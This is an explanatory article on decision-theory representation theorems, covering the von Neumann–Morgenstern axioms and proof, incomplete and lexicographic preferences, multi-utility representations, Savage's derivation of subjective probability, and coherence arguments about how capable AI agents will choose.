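# Representation theorems and coherence arguments about rational agents, and how far choice data can support them

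## Preferences, axioms and what a representation theorem states

In decision theory, a representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, they match the ranking given by some numerical function of a stated form, usually called a utility function. Often the converse also holds, so only preferences that obey the axioms match such a ranking. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The best-known representation theorem comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. An agent that obeys its four axioms ranks gambles exactly as though it had assigned a utility to every outcome and compared the gambles' average utilities. Economists base models of consumers on such theorems, philosophers use them to spell out what rational choice consists in, and since the late 2000s some writers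 on artificial intelligence have used them to predict how very capable machines will act.

*Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026) traces the idea of valuing a gamble by its average utility, rather than its average payout in money, to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Bernoulli took utility as given and used it to explain preferences. The modern theorems instead derive utility from preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in the 1900s that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should study only which of two things a person ranks higher. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched, without a full proof, how to derive the strength of a person's desires and beliefs from her preferences. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known and derived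 only the utilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both, and economists mostly adopted his version.

A theorem that starts from the claim that an agent's preferences are consistent and concludes that the agent maximizes expected utility ought to arouse some suspicion, because the conclusion sounds much stronger than the premise. To some extent, the axioms require more than consistency in the everyday sense, and the conclusion also amounts to less than it seems to.

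### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

The theorems start from a single relation, X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as preferred as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent, written X ∼ Y, when both hold. When neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y. *Utility Theory* (Fishburn 1968), an early survey of the field, calls such options incomparable.

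A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may pick either option. The standard test is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two identical train tickets will take whichever one comes with a free coffee. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* sets out a case from the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which a student choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy prefers neither to the other. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, she prefers the improved legal career to the original one, but she may still not prefer it to philosophy. If she doesn't, she has a gap, because had she been indifferent at the start, the extra money should have made her prefer law.

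The step from "indifferent" to "should have tipped the balance" assumes transitivity: if the student prefers the improved career to the original, and is indifferent between the original and philosophy, then she prefers the improved career to philosophy. Raleigh objects that one could instead assume that she can rank any two options, and conclude from her answers that she is indifferent and that her preferences are not transitive. Her answers are inconsistent with the two assumptions together, but do not by themselves determine which one to drop.

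The backward reading is sometimes clearly right. Suppose cups of coffee differ by single grains of sugar, and a drinker who dislikes sugar can taste a difference of twenty grains but not of ten. He prefers the unsweetened cup to the cup with twenty grains, but has no preference between the cup with ten and either of the others. His answers have the same pattern as the student's, but nobody would say he is unable to compare coffees, because he just cannot taste small differences. The student can see the $1,000 in every comparison, so a gap is the better diagnosis in her case, though the philosopher Donald Regan has held that a rational person in her position is merely uncertain which career is better. The small-improvement test therefore detects gaps only in an agent whose preferences one already takes to be transitive.

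### Lotteries and the four axioms

To cover risk, the theory uses lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, with the probabilities given. The notation pX + (1−p)Y means the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. X and Y may themselves be lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. A now common formulation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses four axioms.

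- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Someone who can neither rank the loss of the pyramids against the extinction of the giant panda nor call them equally bad violates it.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, must like tea at least as much as water.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok must still favour Cardiff when a coin toss may cancel either trip.
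- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Someone who crosses a road to pick up a $10 bill accepts a tiny chance of death for a small gain.

Some people feel that no chance of death, however small, could be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that they take such chances all the time without thinking of them that way, for example when they cross a road.

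The theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that X ≽ Y exactly when the probability-weighted average of u under X is at least the average under Y. Proving that the axioms suffice takes some work, but the idea of representing a ranking by numbers can be fully explained with a much simpler case that has no lotteries.

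### Numbering a ranking

An agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive if and only if the options can be given numerical scores such that X ≽ Y (X is at least as preferred as Y) exactly when X's score is at least as great as Y's. This is a representation theorem, and it can be proved as follows. Suppose the preferences are complete and transitive, and let each option's score be the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as preferred as. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity every option counted in Y's score is also counted in X's, so X scores no lower. If X ≻ Y, then X's score also counts X itself, which Y's does not, so X scores strictly higher. The scores therefore reproduce the ranking. Conversely, any ranking read off from numbers is complete and transitive, because "at least as great as" has both properties among numbers.

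Economists call a utility function ordinal when it represents only the order of an agent's preferences, not how much the agent likes each option. If tea, coffee and water have utilities 3, 2 and 1, then 1,000, 2 and −7 represent the same preferences equally well, as do any other three numbers in the same order. Averaging ordinal utilities is a mistake because the comparison between averages depends on which numbers are used, as an example in the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory shows. Two options have utilities 2 and 4, and two others have utilities 0 and 5. An even chance between the first two has an average utility of 3, and an even chance between the other two has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second pair now has the higher average. Making averages meaningful requires preferences over lotteries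 and axioms about those preferences.

Without completeness, as Fishburn notes, one can still assign numbers so that a strictly preferred option always gets the higher number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, since the two options may be incomparable. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) uses this kind of utility to develop a theory of lotteries parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A later approach represents the agent by a family of utility functions and attributes a preference to the agent only where all of them agree. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a theorem of this sort in which the family is, in general, uncountable. It also quotes Aumann's description of completeness as "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

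A utility function cannot always represent preferences that are complete and transitive. Suppose the options are all pairs of real numbers, say a design's safety and its cheapness, and an agent prefers the safer design and uses cheapness only to break ties. These preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. They are complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents them.

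Suppose a utility function u represented these preferences. For every safety level x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) exceeds u(x, 0), and we can pick a fraction between the two values. For any higher safety level y, the agent prefers (y, 0) to (x, 1), so u(y, 0) exceeds u(x, 1), and the fraction picked for y is larger than the one picked for x. Each real number x would then have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

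These preferences have no utility function because there are too many safety levels, not because safety takes strict priority. If safety comes only in whole grades i = 0, 1, 2, ..., while cheapness j can be any non-negative number, then i + j/(1+j) is a utility function. The second term is always less than 1, so no amount of cheapness makes up for a grade of safety. Fishburn gives the condition that, together with completeness and transitivity, is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist. There must be a countable set of options (one whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on) such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, some member of the set ranks between them or level with one of them. Lexicographic preferences fail this condition when safety can be any real number. Only pairs that begin with x rank between (x, 0) and (x, 1), so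 the set would need at least one member for each real number x, and a countable set has too few.

### Structural axioms

It is hard to see that condition as a requirement of rationality. An agent that puts safety strictly first may be unwise, but its preferences are not contradictory, and no one would advise it to change them just so that a countable set of options is suitably placed in its ranking.

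Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, separated "pure" axioms of rationality, which can be thought of as holding anywhere and at any time, from structural axioms, which assume some special feature of the environment or the decision-maker. As a test, he proposed that a pure axiom that holds for a set of options must still hold when some of them are removed. Transitivity passes because removing options cannot create a violation. Savage's theory, by contrast, requires infinitely many possible states of the world, because the agent must be able to divide them as finely in probability as it pleases. Suppes thought this requirement limited where the theory applies and had nothing to do with making a rational decision.

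Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom fails Suppes's test because it asserts that mixtures with suitable probabilities exist, and these can be removed from the set of options. Independence passes if it is read as a rule about whatever mixtures are available, but the theorem also assumes that every mixture of two available lotteries is itself available, and this assumption fails. Completeness passes, but many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. They hold that rationality governs the judgements an agent makes and does not oblige it to make one about every pair. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other requirements. Suppes's test therefore identifies axioms that need a rich supply of options, but it does not settle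 whether rationality requires the rest. An agent can meet Jeffrey's standard of consistency even if no single utility function represents its preferences.

Some structural axioms add no observable restrictions to a theory. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (Dale, 2022) proves this for the countable-set condition, which it calls separability. Any finite pattern of preferences that can arise under a theory of the ordinary logical kind can also arise among countably many options, where the condition holds automatically, so adding it to the theory never rules out an observation. Dale quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who regards the axiom as a drawback one accepts in order to use a certain mathematical model. Continuity is a more substantive assumption because it excludes agents with absolute priorities, such as one that would accept no risk of death for money, and some people think such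 priorities are reasonable.

### Description, norm and prediction

The same axiom can serve as three different claims. Read as a description, transitivity is the claim that people who prefer x to y and y to z also prefer x to z, and experiments can count against it. Psychologists began serious tests of utility theories around 1950, and by 1968 Fishburn had reported that most of the theories tested were "not notoriously good predictors" of what many of the subjects chose.

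If transitivity is read as a norm, a person who violates it has a reason to reconsider her judgements, but her violation does not refute the axiom. Fishburn adds that the theory does not specify which judgements she should revise. Economists often shift between describing choices and prescribing them, which is odd for a science. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* contrasts this with chemistry, which does not prescribe how molecules should behave.

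The third reading is a prediction about how capable agents will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, opens Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an AI would care which formalism academics like. The usual answer is that an agent that violates the axioms is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with less than it could have kept, and that a sufficiently competent agent will avoid this. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines this argument for systems at least as capable as people. The argument concludes only that such systems would behave as if they maximized expected utility, whatever goes on inside them. People's violations of the axioms in laboratory experiments do not refute this prediction. It depends on the premise that competence removes violations, which a philosopher's conviction that one ought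 to obey the axioms does not support.

The meaning of "preference" tends to vary from one reading to another. Thoma records two usages in *Decision Theory*: a judgement about which option is more worth choosing, and a disposition to choose. Bales adopts the second because the aim is to predict behaviour. Gaps are common if preferences are judgements. Completeness can look automatic if they are dispositions, because an agent that has to choose will choose something. But the student with the two careers, if made to choose repeatedly, might sometimes take law and sometimes philosophy, and continue to do so after the raise. If this pattern counts as indifference, her preferences are complete but not transitive.

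Developers also commonly use forced choices of this kind to collect the human judgements they use to train AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people comparing two alternatives must always state a preference and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person who finds some alternatives incomparable can then appear to be making mistakes.

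## How the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms yield a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives an agent's utilities from its preferences, including which risks it would accept. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, and Rome to a remote village. This ranking doesn't show whether Rome is nearly as good as Paris or barely better than the village. To find out, we can offer the traveller a choice between Rome for certain and a gamble that yields Paris with probability p and the village otherwise, and vary p until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when p is 0.7, Rome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where Paris has 1 and the village has 0. Li (2025) uses these three holidays and this number to illustrate the theorem in *From Axioms to Algorithms*.

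Rome's utility also determines how the traveller ranks gambles that include Rome. Consider a lottery with a 50% chance of Paris, a 20% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of the village. Rome is as good as a 70% chance of Paris with the village otherwise, so we can replace the Rome prize with that gamble. The lottery then gives a 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 chance of Paris and a 0.36 chance of the village. The traveller prefers Rome for certain to this lottery, because Rome is as good as a 0.70 chance of Paris. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.64.

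### The proof

The theorem is that this procedure works for any finite number of outcomes if the agent obeys the four axioms. Denti's lecture notes, *Expected Utility* (2015), give a short proof along the following lines.

Completeness and transitivity imply that the agent can rank the outcomes from best to worst. Since there are finitely many outcomes, some outcome A is ranked at least as high as every other, and some outcome C is ranked at least as low. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, independence implies that it is indifferent between all lotteries, so assigning every outcome a utility of 0 represents its preferences. Suppose instead that A ≻ C, and let L(p) be the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

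Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome, A, is always better. For any p above 0, L(p) ≻ C, since L(p) is C with a probability-p share of it replaced by A. Now compare L(0.8) with L(0.6). A three-quarters chance of L(0.8) and a one-quarter chance of C gives A with probability 0.6, so it is the same lottery as L(0.6). L(0.8) can be written as a three-quarters chance of L(0.8) and a one-quarter chance of L(0.8). The two lotteries differ only in the last quarter, where one has L(0.8) and the other has C, so by independence L(0.8) ≻ L(0.6). The same argument works for any p > q, with q/p in place of three-quarters.

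This argument treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble as identical to a single gamble with the same overall chances. This assumption is already part of the definition of a lottery as a probability distribution over outcomes. The theory therefore doesn't cover an agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw.

For each outcome X, the agent is indifferent between X and L(p) at exactly one value of p. That value is 1 if X is as good as A and 0 if X is as good as C. Otherwise A ≻ X ≻ C, and the values of p for which L(p) ≻ X fill the upper part of the range from 0 to 1. Let r be the lower edge of that part.

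- If L(r) ≻ X, then by continuity some mixture of L(r) with C is still better than X. But that mixture has a chance of A below r, where L(p) is not better than X.
- If X ≻ L(r), then by continuity X is still better than some mixture of L(r) with A. But that mixture has a chance of A above r, where L(p) is better than X.

Neither is possible, so by completeness the agent is indifferent between X and L(r). r is the only such value, because the agent is never indifferent between L(p) and L(q) when p and q differ. We call r the utility of X, written u(X).

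By independence, we can then replace X with L(u(X)) wherever X occurs in a lottery. We can replace the outcomes one at a time, because any lottery with several possible outcomes is a mixture of one of them and a lottery over the rest. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove this as a separate lemma in their computer-checked version of the theorem. Suppose the lottery yields outcomes X₁, ..., Xₙ with probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ. After the last replacement, only A and C remain, and the total chance of A is p₁u(X₁) + ... + pₙu(Xₙ), which is the lottery's expected utility. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and this gamble on A and C.

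To compare two lotteries, we reduce both to gambles on A and C. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher chance of A, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the theorem's conclusion.

The substitution step needs a rule for indifference: if X ∼ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ∼ pY + (1−p)Z. The common formulation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom covers only strict preference. Li adds the indifference rule as a second clause, but it already follows from the strict version and the other axioms. Suppose X ∼ Y and both are better than Z, but the agent strictly prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X. By continuity, it still prefers the mixture with Y after we add a little more Z. But adding Z amounts to replacing Y with a mixture of Y and Z, which is worse than Y and therefore worse than X. By independence, the agent must then prefer the mixture with X, which is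 a contradiction. Similar short arguments cover the cases where Z is better than X and Y or equally good.

Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys the four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because they follow the numerical order of the expected utilities. Independence holds because mixing X and Y with the same Z multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, which is positive, so their ranking stays the same. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture moves continuously from one lottery's value to the other's as the probability changes. Parsert and Kaliszyk's checked theorem covers both directions.

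If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one. In that case, Denti assigns utilities 0 and 1 to two reference outcomes, runs the proof on any range of lotteries that includes both, and shows that overlapping ranges give the same utility to each lottery they share. Herstein and Milnor proved a more general theorem in 1953, using a much weaker independence axiom. It requires only that if X ∼ Y, an even chance of X or Z is as good as an even chance of Y or Z. Denti remarks that the proof from this axiom is much harder.

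### What is arbitrary about the numbers

The choice of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst was a convention. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does any function v = au + b with a > 0, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation of u. No other function does. Suppose that v also represents the preferences when we average it. The agent is indifferent between X and L(u(X)), so v must give them the same average:

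v(X) = u(X)v(A) + (1 − u(X))v(C) = [v(A) − v(C)]u(X) + v(C).

So v is a positive affine transformation of u, with a = v(A) − v(C) and b = v(C).

For example, with a = 4 and b = 1, the traveller's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 become 5, 3.8 and 1. Li's text gives 5, 3.5 and 1 instead. This slip in an illustration does not affect the checked theorem, but it shows how little freedom there is in choosing the numbers. Li's numbers have the right order but represent different preferences. With them, a 65% chance of Paris and a 35% chance of the village would average 3.6, which is better than Rome at 3.5, whereas the original traveller prefers Rome whenever the chance of Paris is below 70%.

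Ratios of utility differences are the same for every permitted choice of numbers. The step from the village to Rome is 7/3 times the step from Rome to Paris, whether we calculate it as 0.7/0.3 or as 2.8/1.2. Temperature scales work the same way. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C in Fahrenheit as well as Celsius, but it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. The ratio of 7 to 3 gives the odds at which the traveller is indifferent between Rome and the gamble, so it has a definite meaning in terms of choices. A utility level has no such meaning, and neither does the claim that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

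Comparisons of utility between agents have no meaning either, because we can rescale each agent's utilities separately. Suppose Ann has utilities of 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for the village, while Ben has 0, 0.2 and 1. If they must travel together and we add up their utilities, Paris and the village tie at 1 and Rome gets 0.9. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten represents his preferences just as well but gives the village the highest total. Multiplying Ann's by ten instead gives Paris the highest total. Nothing in the axioms supports making everyone's scale run from 0 to 1, and doing so would give someone who hardly cares where he goes as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

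The uniqueness result applies only to functions that assign each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. If we square every lottery's expected utility on the scale from 0 to 1, the lotteries stay in the same order, so the squares also represent the agent's preferences. Rome and a 70% chance of Paris both get 0.49, but the weighted average of the squares for Paris and the village is 0.7. The ratio of 7 to 3 therefore depends on the decision to represent preferences by averages, and the theorem does not show that anything in an agent's mind corresponds to the numbers.

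Once the ends of the scale are fixed, an agent's preferences over lotteries with n outcomes depend on only n − 2 numbers. For the traveller, a single number determines the ranking of infinitely many lotteries. The premise is correspondingly strong, because the theorem assumes that we know the agent's choice between every pair of lotteries, as Lim and Strzalecki point out in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (2026).

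### Without continuity

Suppose the traveller might also die in a plane crash, and she prefers any safe lottery to any lottery with even the slightest chance of a crash. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies outcomes of this kind in the context of AI safety and shows that such preferences violate continuity. The traveller prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a crash. A gamble between Paris and a crash is worse than Rome whenever the chance of Paris is below 1, and better than Rome when it is 1. She is never indifferent between the gamble and Rome, so the proof cannot assign a utility to Rome.

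The other three axioms still yield a representation, but it gives each outcome a list of utilities instead of a single utility. The agent averages each entry separately and compares the resulting lists in lexicographic (dictionary) order. Shakerinava and colleagues credit this theorem to Hausner (1954). According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had already briefly considered the idea.

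The traveller's utilities need only two entries. Let Paris be (0, 1), Rome (0, 0.7), the village (0, 0) and a crash (−1, 0). A trip to Paris with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash averages (−0.000001, 0.999999), which ranks below even the village because its first entry is negative. If two trips have the same chance of a crash, she compares them by ordinary expected utility.

The numbers are also less constrained than before. We can rescale each entry by a positive factor and shift it, and we can add any multiple of the first entry to the second. The second entry for a crash is therefore arbitrary. Changing it from 0 to −50 doesn't affect the agent's preferences, because the second entry matters only when two trips have the same chance of a crash, and then the change lowers both averages equally. Such an agent would seldom use the second entry, since two real options rarely carry exactly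 the same risk of disaster.

Hausner's theorem requires independence for indifference as well as for strict preference, because without continuity, independence for strict preference does not imply independence for indifference. Suppose an agent always minimizes the chance of a crash. If two trips have the same nonzero chance of a crash, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of Paris, but if both trips are perfectly safe, it is indifferent between Paris and Rome. This agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence for strict preference. It violates independence for indifference, because it is indifferent between Paris and Rome but prefers Paris once each is mixed with the same chance of a crash.

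### Without independence

Part of the procedure still works without independence. We have to assume directly that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery, which previously followed from independence. Economists call this monotonicity with respect to first-order stochastic dominance. For each lottery or outcome, we can then find the chance of Paris that makes the traveller indifferent. We assign that chance to the lottery as its number, and these numbers represent her preferences.

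The averaging fails, so one can no longer calculate a lottery's number from the numbers of its outcomes. For example, the traveller may think Rome is as good as a 70% chance of Paris, but think a lottery with a 50% chance of Paris, a 20% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of the village is only as good as a 60% chance of Paris. Expected utility requires 64%.

*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a triangular diagram that the economist Jacob Marschak introduced in 1950. Each point in the triangle is a lottery over three outcomes. A point's height is the chance of the best outcome, its distance from the left edge is the chance of the worst, and the middle outcome has the remaining chance. An indifference curve connects lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Completeness, transitivity and continuity ensure that these curves do not cross, but allow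 them to bend.

Independence makes the indifference curves parallel straight lines. They are straight because a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them, so the whole segment between them lies on one curve. They are parallel because mixing both lotteries with a third in the same proportion shrinks the segment without turning it, and by independence the agent remains indifferent between its ends. Only the slope remains to be determined. For the traveller it is 7/3, meaning that a 7-percentage-point higher chance of Paris makes up for a 3-point higher chance of the village, with both increases taken from the chance of Rome. A steeper slope means greater aversion to risk.

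Theories that relax independence allow other patterns of indifference curves. Weighted utility theory gives each outcome a weight as well as a utility, and values a lottery by dividing the average of weight times utility by the average weight. Its curves are straight but typically fan out, becoming steeper towards the top left of the triangle, where the lotteries are better. In Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, the curves are also straight, but they fan out among lotteries worse than the middle outcome and fan in among better ones. In rank-dependent utility theory, the agent distorts the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one before averaging, and the curves are not straight. Economists developed these theories largely to accommodate choices people make in experiments.

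### Without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted the completeness axiom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" whether this idealization is appropriate. The paper also quotes Aumann, who thought that all the axioms fail as descriptions of people but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

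Suppose the traveller prefers Rome to a 60% chance of Paris, and prefers an 80% chance of Paris to Rome, but cannot rank Rome against any chance strictly between the two. Raising the chance of Paris from 70% to 71% does not make her prefer it to Rome, so she has a preferential gap and is not indifferent. The proof fails at the step that infers indifference from the absence of a strict preference, and Rome's utility has a range of candidates.

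We can represent her preferences with two utility functions. Both assign 1 to Paris and 0 to the village, but one assigns 0.6 to Rome and the other 0.8. She finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under both functions. A lottery with a 50% chance of Paris, a 20% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of the village averages 0.62 under the first function and 0.66 under the second. She therefore prefers it to a 60% chance of Paris and a 40% chance of the village, which averages 0.6 under both. But she has a gap between the first lottery and Rome for certain, because the lottery is better than Rome under the first function and worse under the second.

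This is called a multi-utility representation. A single function of the kind Aumann used would lose information. For example, the one that gives Rome 0.7 puts Rome above a 65% chance of Paris, although she doesn't rank the two. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that, given suitable continuity, a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences exactly. The set is like a committee that ranks two lotteries only when its members are unanimous. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that some economic decision-makers actually consist of several agents with their own utility functions.

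The proof is geometric. For each pair with X ≽ Y, subtracting Y's probabilities from X's gives an arrow. By independence, any two lotteries that differ in the direction of that arrow are ranked the same way. The arrows form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Every such cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each of which corresponds to a utility function. The traveller's cone is a flat wedge with two edges, so two functions are enough. With four outcomes the cone can be round, and then no finite set of functions is enough. The set is also not unique. For example, the traveller's set could include a third function that gives Rome 0.7 without changing the ranking, because the third function agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other.

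Dropping completeness also requires a different continuity axiom. The traveller prefers Rome to a 60% chance of Paris, and prefers that gamble to the village. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom then implies that some mixture of Rome and the village is still better than the gamble. But however small the chance of the village, one of her utility functions gives the mixture an average utility below 0.6, so she does not prefer it. She therefore violates the axiom even though she gives nothing absolute priority. McCarthy and colleagues instead use a condition introduced by Aumann, under which Y is at least as good as Z if every mixture of X and Y that contains some X is better than Z. With finitely many outcomes, this condition and independence are enough for a multi-utility representation of transitive preferences. McCarthy and colleagues prove that they are not always enough with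 infinitely many outcomes, which answers a question that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open.

Independence can support a representation even without completeness, transitivity and continuity. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* proves such a theorem, in the spirit of a "coalitional" representation due to Hara, Ok and Riella. Roughly, the agent has several groups of utility functions, and weakly prefers X to Y if every function in at least one group gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. Majority voting in a committee of three is an example, with each pair of members as a group. If one member ranks Paris above Rome above the village, another ranks Rome above the village above Paris, and the third ranks the village above Paris above Rome, then the committee prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to the village and the village to Paris. These preferences are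 cyclic, but they obey independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change any member's vote between them.

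## How probabilities are derived from preferences along with utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities of outcomes as known, which is reasonable for a roulette wheel. But a businessman may have to decide what to buy before an election, when nobody can tell him the chance that a particular candidate will win. A theorem for his situation has to show how to derive from his choices both how probable he thinks each election result is and how much he values each outcome.

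In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti measured a person's degrees of belief by the odds at which she would bet. *On rereading Savage* (2021) presents this approach as one of two strands that led to Savage's theory, the other being von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The approach takes the value of money for granted, but odds are hard to interpret if we don't know how much someone values money. A person who will pay at most $30 for a ticket that yields $100 if it rains may think rain unlikely, or she may just dislike risk. Savage avoided this difficulty by comparing bets with the same prize.

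### States, outcomes and acts

Savage described a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state describes the world in every relevant respect. Exactly one state is true, and the agent doesn't know which. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent's preferences rank acts.

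*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) goes through Savage's example. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and John has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |
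| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |

John would naturally start from how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, and work out his preferences from those. The theorem instead derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, but his preferences among these three acts are not enough to determine them. Suppose he would rather break the egg into the bowl than throw it away, and that his utility is 1 for a six-egg omelette and 0 for no omelette. If a five-egg omelette is worth 0.8 to him, wasted egg or not, he must think the probability that the egg is good is above 0.8. If it is worth 0.5, that probability only has to be above 0.5.

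### The sure-thing principle

Savage's central axiom is the sure-thing principle. In his illustration, reprinted in *The sure-thing principle* (2012), a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy.

More exactly, the axiom is that if two acts have the same outcomes everywhere outside some event, the agent's preference between them depends only on their outcomes within that event. The businessman's conclusion follows by comparing buying and not buying with a third act, which has the outcome of buying if the Republican wins and the outcome of not buying if the Democrat wins. Buying differs from the third act only if the Democrat wins, and buying is better in that case, so he prefers buying to the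 third act. The third act differs from not buying only if the Republican wins, and the outcome of buying is better in that case too, so he prefers the third act to not buying. By transitivity, he prefers buying to not buying. The principle plays the same role for events as independence does for lotteries. However, the businessman could not choose the third act, because he has to decide before the election.

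*Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) lists Savage's other axioms. The agent's preferences over acts must be complete and transitive. It must rank outcomes in the same order whichever event they occur in, except for events it treats as impossible. Its choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the prize. It must prefer some outcomes to others. A continuity axiom allows these preferences to be represented numerically.

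### From bets to numbers

Suppose the traveller can choose between two bets. One wins her a trip to Paris if it rains tomorrow, the other wins her the same trip if it snows, and she gets the remote village if she loses. Savage defines "she thinks rain more probable than snow" to mean that she prefers the bet on rain. It doesn't matter how much she likes Paris, because both bets have the same prize. The axiom about prizes ensures that she would also prefer the bet on rain if the prize were Rome.

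The sure-thing principle makes this order behave like an order of probabilities. Suppose that rain, snow and fog exclude one another, and that she prefers a bet on rain to a bet on snow. Both bets lose if there is fog. If we change both so that they win in fog, they still have the same result there, so her preference stays the same. She therefore thinks "rain or fog" more probable than "snow or fog". Such rules alone do not guarantee that any probabilities match the order. Gaifman and Liu note that in 1959 Kraft and colleagues found a counterexample with only five states.

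Savage's continuity axiom, together with his other axioms, ensures that an agent's preferences determine a unique numerical probability for each event. It requires that if the agent prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing the outcome of either act within any one of them would not change the preference. The possible sequences of a thousand coin tosses illustrate such a division, because each sequence is extremely improbable.

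Abdellaoui and Wakker's proof uses a small event as a unit for measuring probability. We pick such an event and keep separating equally probable events from the remaining states until what is left is less probable than the unit. Suppose this gives ten equally probable pieces and a remainder. If the traveller thinks rain is more probable than three pieces together but no more probable than four, its probability lies between 3/11 and 4/10. The lower bound divides by eleven because the remainder might be almost as probable as a piece. With a thousand pieces, she might rank rain between 349 and 350 of them, which puts its probability between 349/1001 and 350/1000. The bounds converge on a single number as the pieces shrink, so only one probability function fits her preferences.

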